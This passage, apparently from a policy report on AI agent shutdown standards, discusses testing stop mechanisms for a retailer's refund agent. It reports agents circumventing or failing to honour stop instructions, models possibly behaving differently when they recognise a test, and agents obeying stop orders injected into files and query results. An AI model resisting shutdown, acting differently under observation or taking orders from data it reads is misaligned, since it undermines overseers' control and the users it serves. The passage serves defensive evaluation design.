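A standard should therefore apply its pass-or-fail stop requirement to the application, at points outside the model such as credentials, the software that runs the agent, and the network. The Singapore AI Safety Institute likewise recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. Test results would be unreliable evidence for a requirement that "the model shall comply with stop instructions", because the model might behave differently if the instruction were reworded or if it recognised the test.

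The retailer can test the outside mechanism by replacing the model with a simple program that ignores every message and orders refunds as fast as it can. If the stop still works within ten seconds, it does not depend on the model's cooperation. The program cannot recognise a test and behave differently, so its results do not have that weakness of behavioural evidence. But it does not look for ways around the controls, so people still have to test for those separately.

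That limitation is the best reason to test the model's behaviour as well. In July, OpenAI's agents found a way through a rebuilt service, so a model that works against a stop makes the outer layers more likely to fail. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* discusses an agent profile from Berkeley that recommends safeguards against agents circumventing a shutdown, alongside automatic and manual stops.

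Behavioural tests can also help developers improve an application's design. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check and its accompanying instructions, Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks was 23.0%, compared with 0.0% in the main experiment. Qwen's was 47.5%. Developers can easily add such a check to an agent. Reports of these results should give the model version, the setting and the number of separate tasks, so that buyers can compare models and retest after an update. The results would not replace a test of the switch, because Biyani and colleagues recorded only replies and did not check whether a program had ended.

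A model can also stop too readily. In another test without signatures, Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files and query results that the agents read during their work. An agent should not take orders from such data, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never stopped. A customer could try to stop the refund agent in the same way, by writing a stop order into a complaint. The retailer should include such complaints in its tests and count every resulting stop as a failure.
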